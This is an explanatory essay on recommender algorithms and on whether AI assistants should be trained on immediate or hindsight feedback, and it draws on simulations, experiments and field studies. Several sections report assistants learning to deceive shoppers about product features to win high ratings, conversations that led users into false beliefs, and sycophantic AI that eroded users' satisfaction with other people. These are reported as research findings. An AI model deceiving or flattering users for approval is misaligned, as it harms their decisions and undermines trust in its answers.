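A platform that recommends only worthy items will often lose the user to something worse, because the user is free to leave. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with few other options.

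The table shows this with c at 0.25 and f at 0.75. One user's alternative is online gambling, with an enrichment of 1 and a choice score of 5.5. Another user's is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 12 and a choice score of 4.5. The last two columns show each user's final enrichment if the platform recommends only that item.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score | Result for the gambler | Result for the student |
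|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1, gambles | 12, studies |
| Popular science video | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6, watches | 6, watches |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 | 2, watches | 2, watches |

For the gambler, the best recommendation is the popular science video. Ranking by ratings would put the documentary first, and the gambler would ignore it and gamble. Ranking by clicks would put the cat video first, which is poor but better than gambling. For the student, the best recommendation is the documentary, because the student will decline it and study. Adding options can also do harm, because a gambler shown all three items would watch the cat video.

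The platform usually doesn't know what else the user could be doing, so Anwar and colleagues' rule averages over the possibilities. For each item, it calculates

P(chosen) × the item's enrichment + P(not chosen) × the expected enrichment of the alternative,

and recommends the item with the highest total. Suppose a user's alternative is gambling 60% of the time and studying 40% of the time. The documentary then gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.4 and the popular science video gives 6, so the platform recommends the video. This rule is "locally greedy", meaning that it considers only the current round. Anwar and colleagues prove that it is nevertheless optimal over any number of rounds if the platform knows everything except which alternative is available at the time.

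They first tested the rule on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items. It produced more enrichment than recommending by ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It still did best when the program had to estimate the scores from past clicks and ratings, but the program also needed the average enrichment of people's alternatives, which a platform would have to ask them about. When the alternatives were tempting but poor, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, as it does for the gambler.

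The second test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It contains no record of which films people were offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated one. They treated some of the films people had rated as alternatives outside the platform, and assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment only (f = 1). They then fitted their model to these data and tested the competing rules on users simulated from it. Their rule did best again, but the simulated users followed the model's assumptions, so this result is not evidence that real people would benefit.

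### Whether ratings can carry the inference

Even if f is greater than c, ratings can put items in the wrong order. With f at 0.75, an item with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 1 has a rating score of 4.75, while an item with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 6 scores 5.25. The second item ranks higher although it is worth less.

A more basic difficulty is that clicks and ratings can't confirm the assumption that f is greater than c. The documentary would have the same choice score of 4 and rating score of 8 if c were 0.75, f were 0.25, and the documentary had an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10. Its choice score would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, and its rating score would be 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8. Swapping enrichment and temptation in this way for every item and every alternative leaves all the choices and ratings unchanged. The data can show that people rate differently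 from how they choose, but concluding that the ratings are the better guide to what is good for them requires the assumption that f is greater than c.

The assumption may not hold in some settings. Someone who rates a video as it ends may still be excited by it, and someone's five-star rating of a documentary may reflect the person they would like to be. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose between their system and one that maximises engagement, and expect users to always choose the former. Such a choice would show what people want when they choose in advance, but as Bernheim and Rangel argued about similar choices, it wouldn't show that this preference should prevail.

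### What it takes to train the algorithm

Users can also try to influence recommendations by refusing to watch things they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, the user's reflective system determines whether they engage with an item, and their impulsive system determines for how long. The algorithm is designed to prolong engagement and estimates what type of user it has.

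Suppose a user gets a reward of 10 from calm music and 8 from a favourite singer, whose songs are distracting but keep the user listening twice as long. Most other users really do prefer the singer, so the algorithm plays the singer by default. Refusing the singer once costs the user 8 now but identifies them as someone who wants calm music, which they then get every time. If the user discounts each later interaction by a factor γ (gamma), refusing is worthwhile when γ × 10 is greater than 8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) interactions, which must exceed

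reward of the better item / (reward of the better item − reward of the tempting item).

Here the horizon must exceed 10/2 = 5 interactions. A user with a shorter horizon listens to the singer every time and collects 800 over 100 interactions, whereas a user with a longer horizon collects 990. If the singer were worth 9.5, the horizon would have to exceed 20, and the user would also gain less from each improved recommendation. If enough users wanted calm music, the algorithm would be easier to steer and this threshold would not apply.

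A button for showing disinterest can reduce the burden, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. The user can press it each time the singer comes up and still listen almost half the time, instead of having to give up the singer completely to send a clear signal. If the annoyance of pressing it counts as 0.5, the necessary horizon falls from 5 to 3.25. The button helps less when the tempting item is more absorbing. If the singer kept the user listening ten times as long as calm music, the horizon would fall only to 4.85, because the user could listen only about a tenth of the time without prompting the algorithm to recommend more of the singer.

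Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Real users would probably need more patience than these figures suggest, since they may not know which refusals the algorithm registers. Their attempts to influence the algorithm also make it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. A user may skip a song because they dislike it, or because they like it too much and want to stop the platform from playing it.

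### Experiments with stated preferences

Some researchers have asked people what they want to see and ranked content accordingly. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people. Some received recommendations based on their actual preferences, and others received ones based on the preferences they ideally wanted to have. The second group clicked somewhat less, but felt better off and were more likely to think their time was well spent. They were also willing to pay more, so a platform might not lose money by switching to ideal preferences.

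In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which list each came from. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers usually vary.

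| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

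Twitter's own experiments found that the engagement algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet overall, users only slightly preferred the tweets it selected to the latest ones, and they liked its political tweets less than the latest ones. Engagement was therefore a misleading measure of stated preferences mainly for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 collected for them. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the other. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those after reading the engagement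 feed. Nobody used this third feed, so the analysis can't show whether people would have stayed on the platform or remained satisfied with it.

The political side effect may depend on how people express their preferences. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered ones did, but contained a similar amount of news from across the political divide. The participants had said they wanted politically diverse views. People may think about balance when they choose a whole feed, but have little reason to when they judge one tweet at a time.

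How researchers ask people what they want also affects whether people like the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described the feed they wanted in an interview, while others specified it by hand in a structured format. Interviewed participants preferred their new feed to the baseline 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time and had no preference 23% of the time. Feeds that people specified by hand did no better than the baseline, so asking people what they want is not enough if the format makes it hard for them to explain.

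A platform can also improve a feed without asking each user for their preferences. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month field test that compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a feed that demoted very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. But the researchers chose what to demote, so participants' enjoyment shows that they tolerated the change, not that they would have asked for it.

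## Judging AI assistance at once or in hindsight

People get most of the enjoyment from a video while watching it, but advice from a chat assistant often matters only after they act on it. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Yet developers mostly collect interaction-time feedback, which people give during or just after an exchange, before they know its consequences. People give hindsight feedback later, once they have experienced the consequences or seen them revealed or simulated. If the two ratings differ, the later one may be closer to the person's reflective preference, depending on why the rating changed.

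### How an early rating rewards false hope

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated customer who needs a television with 8K resolution. Two of the three sets on sale have it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The shop's data don't give the resolution of the third, which costs $1,010. An assistant trained on interaction-time feedback told the customer that the cheapest set had 8K too, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback recommended the set at $1,438.

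Suppose an 8K set is worth $1,600 to the customer and any other set $600, and the cheapest set turns out not to have 8K. Before delivery, the customer expects to gain $590 from the false answer and $162 from the honest one, so they rate the false answer higher. After delivery, they have lost $410 if they got the false answer and gained the expected $162 if they got the honest one. If developers collect ratings only before delivery, training will make false answers more common, even though nobody intended it.

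Liang and colleagues express the difference as two averages:

foresight value = sum of P(outcome, according to the user's beliefs after the conversation) × U(outcome)

hindsight value = sum of P(outcome, according to a separate model of the world) × U(outcome).

An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to do something that the world model predicts will turn out well.

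Waiting for real people to suffer from bad advice would be slow and often unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. A language model predicts what the user will do and what will happen next, and the rater sees this prediction before giving a rating. Developers can keep the conversation out of this model's prompt so that persuasive wording doesn't affect its predictions. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate model therefore gives the assistant no incentive to deceive. But its errors can still distort training. For example, if it wrongly predicted that cheap televisions would have 8K resolution, training would reward the assistant for recommending them.

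The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping early. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an assistant's total discounted reward is at most 10. The error in the estimated difference between two assistants can be as large as 3.1 if the simulation stops after ten steps, but is less than 0.05 if it stops after fifty.

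### Testing hindsight on shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, rated the assistants and simulated the outcomes. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid.

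In these simulations, interaction-time feedback taught one Llama-2 assistant to please customers and mislead them. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Hindsight feedback produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a positive true utility of 0.18. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself.

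Liang and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B assistants on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked one of two assistants questions from a short fixed list. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers next learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

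| Measure | Assistant trained on interaction-time feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the assistants. Once participants knew what they had bought, the ratings differed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

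The participants judged small models on a simple task, nobody received a real television, and the experimenters told the participants what to want. The results are therefore good evidence that people correct a rating based on a false belief when they learn the truth, but the study didn't test whether hindsight can reveal what someone wants.

### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to look for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. The most common severe kind was severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

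To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analysed a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall.

The pattern was different when the transcript suggested the harm had already happened. Ratings were well below the baseline when users had acted or made value judgements based on what the AI said. Some, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it because it didn't sound like them. But ratings stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most still held the belief.

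These comparisons are between different conversations, so they don't show anyone changing their mind. How the researchers identified harm also explains part of the pattern. They treated expressions of regret as a sign that an action had gone against the user's values, and regretful users would likely give low ratings. Similarly, they counted grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as one sign that a user had adopted a belief. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and probably rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

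Users' higher ratings for disempowering conversations don't necessarily make a trained assistant worse. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and selected the replies that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This selection neither increased nor reduced the share of disempowering replies by much, so the reward model's scores didn't reflect the users' apparent preference for such replies.

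### Asking the same people again

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did follow the same people over time, in a two-week field study of eight participants using a browser extension called BITE. When a participant discussed a topic such as travel, shopping or homework with a chatbot, BITE prompted them for a rating. If an email on the same topic later appeared in their inbox, BITE showed them the conversation again and prompted them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

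The extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later. They lowered their trust rating for 32 of these and raised it for 8. Relevance ratings fell 36 times and rose 18 times, while accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose 3 times. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.045).

With eight participants and five measures, this is weak evidence of a general decline. If most first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, they also had more room to fall than to rise. The interviews are more informative about why people reconsider. Relying on ChatGPT, one participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed. Another became warier of the chatbot's praise because the repeated surveys drew attention to it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge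 that they can't tell whether revised ratings reflect better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was.

### When using the assistant changes what people want

A later rating may also come from someone whose preferences the assistant has helped to change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

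Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The table shows that the shift depended on what people talked about.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
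| Non-personal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused much of the difference. But of the 2,539 people who enrolled, those who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out.

Some of this shift may be due to learning. In two laboratory experiments by Shi and colleagues, people thought AI was more emotionally supportive after talking with it for five minutes than they had before. Someone who finds a service better than expected has a good reason to choose it more often, even if their underlying preferences haven't changed.

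Learning is a less natural explanation for a result in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend users, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended increased over the month, and did so faster with the friendlier versions. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

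A developer who trained on first-day ratings would therefore overestimate how engaging people find a friendly assistant in the long run. Later ratings wouldn't settle the matter, because they would depend on what the developer asked. Over the month, the friendlier versions would look worse on how engaging people found them but better on how much people would miss them.

### Three reasons a rating changes

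New facts, present bias and changed preferences can each alter how a student rates an AI assistant's help with an essay the night before it is due. Suppose getting a finished essay saves the student effort worth 6 tonight, while practising would bring a benefit worth 10 at the exam.

A student without present bias might believe that reading the finished essay will prepare them for the exam as well as writing one. They value practice at 10 and the finished essay at 16, which includes 10 for exam preparation. When they learn that reading it doesn't help, they value it at only 6 and prefer practice. Simulating the exam that night would have corrected their original rating.

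A second student knows all this but has a β of one half. On the night, the finished essay is worth 6 to them and practice only 5. They would learn nothing new from a simulated exam, so their rating wouldn't change. They might favour practice in a rating after the exam, but the beta-delta model doesn't specify how people weigh past effort. Suppose the benefit of practice were only 4, making the finished essay the better choice even with every period weighted equally. If the student now gives last month's effort half weight, they will compare 4 with 3 and wrongly wish they had practised. Schelling had the same worry about Ahab's thanks, because Ahab no longer faced the hot iron when he gave them.

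A third student receives finished essays all term and gradually stops caring about writing well. The benefit they see in practising writing falls from 10 to 4, so they now approve of finished essays they would once have rejected. This approval would count as a success under hindsight feedback.

| Cause | What has changed | How to test for it | Effect of hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Beliefs about the consequences | Reveal the facts at once and ask again | Corrects the rating, if the facts are true and complete |
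| Present bias | How close the costs and benefits are | Give people the same facts well in advance and ask then | None if the outcome is simulated on the spot, uncertain after a real delay |
| Altered preferences | The standard by which people judge | Compare people randomly assigned to different uses | Judges the assistant by the new standard |

Hindsight therefore mainly corrects mistakes about facts. Liang and colleagues' theory has the same scope, since it assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and have fixed preferences. Hired raters can help with present bias, whether or not they see the exam results, because they are not tired and facing a deadline, so the finished essay doesn't tempt them. But they must guess how much the student cares about learning to write.

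### When hindsight misleads

People often judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when they made it, which psychologists call outcome bias. Training an assistant on such judgments can teach it to take bad risks. Suppose cautious advice always gains the user 1, while risky advice gains 2 in 60% of cases and loses 10 in the rest, for an average loss of 2.8. Raters who see one outcome of each and always choose the better one will prefer the risky advice 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to these comparisons will score the risky advice higher, because the comparisons record which outcome was better but not by how much. Developers can address this with simulation, which, unlike real experience, can show raters many possible outcomes of the same advice to judge as a set.

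People may also defend a choice because they made it. In Shi and colleagues' laboratory experiments, participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, but the researchers then assigned their partners at random. People who talked to the AI found it more empathic if they had chosen it, although its replies to the two groups didn't differ in empathy when scored by a language model. This could be rationalisation, but people who choose an AI may also like such conversations more. Developers can reduce the problem by also collecting ratings from people who didn't choose the assistant. Liang and colleagues' shoppers lowered their ratings despite any tendency to rationalise, but they had no real money at stake.

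Hindsight feedback misses a deception that the user never discovers. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer would find that the racks were adjustable and be satisfied, despite having spent $180 more than necessary. Their fuller version of hindsight, which gives raters complete information, would expose this. It works in a simulated shop because the developers have a list of every product's true features. The Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies had no such list, and many acted on the belief without discovering the error. An independent fact-checker could help with verifiable claims, but many of the claims in these conversations were about what other people secretly thought or felt.

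The assistant can also influence the person who later judges it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which people who used a sycophantic AI, which readily affirmed their views, became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They also became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. When people could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. If developers asked these users to rate the AI after three weeks, it might score well partly because the users had come to enjoy human company less.

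Developers could instead ask people what they want before they start using an assistant, and later judge the results by those answers. The assistant would then get no credit for changing what people want. But this method would hold people to views they formed before using the assistant, even if they later found, with good reason, that it helped more than they had expected.
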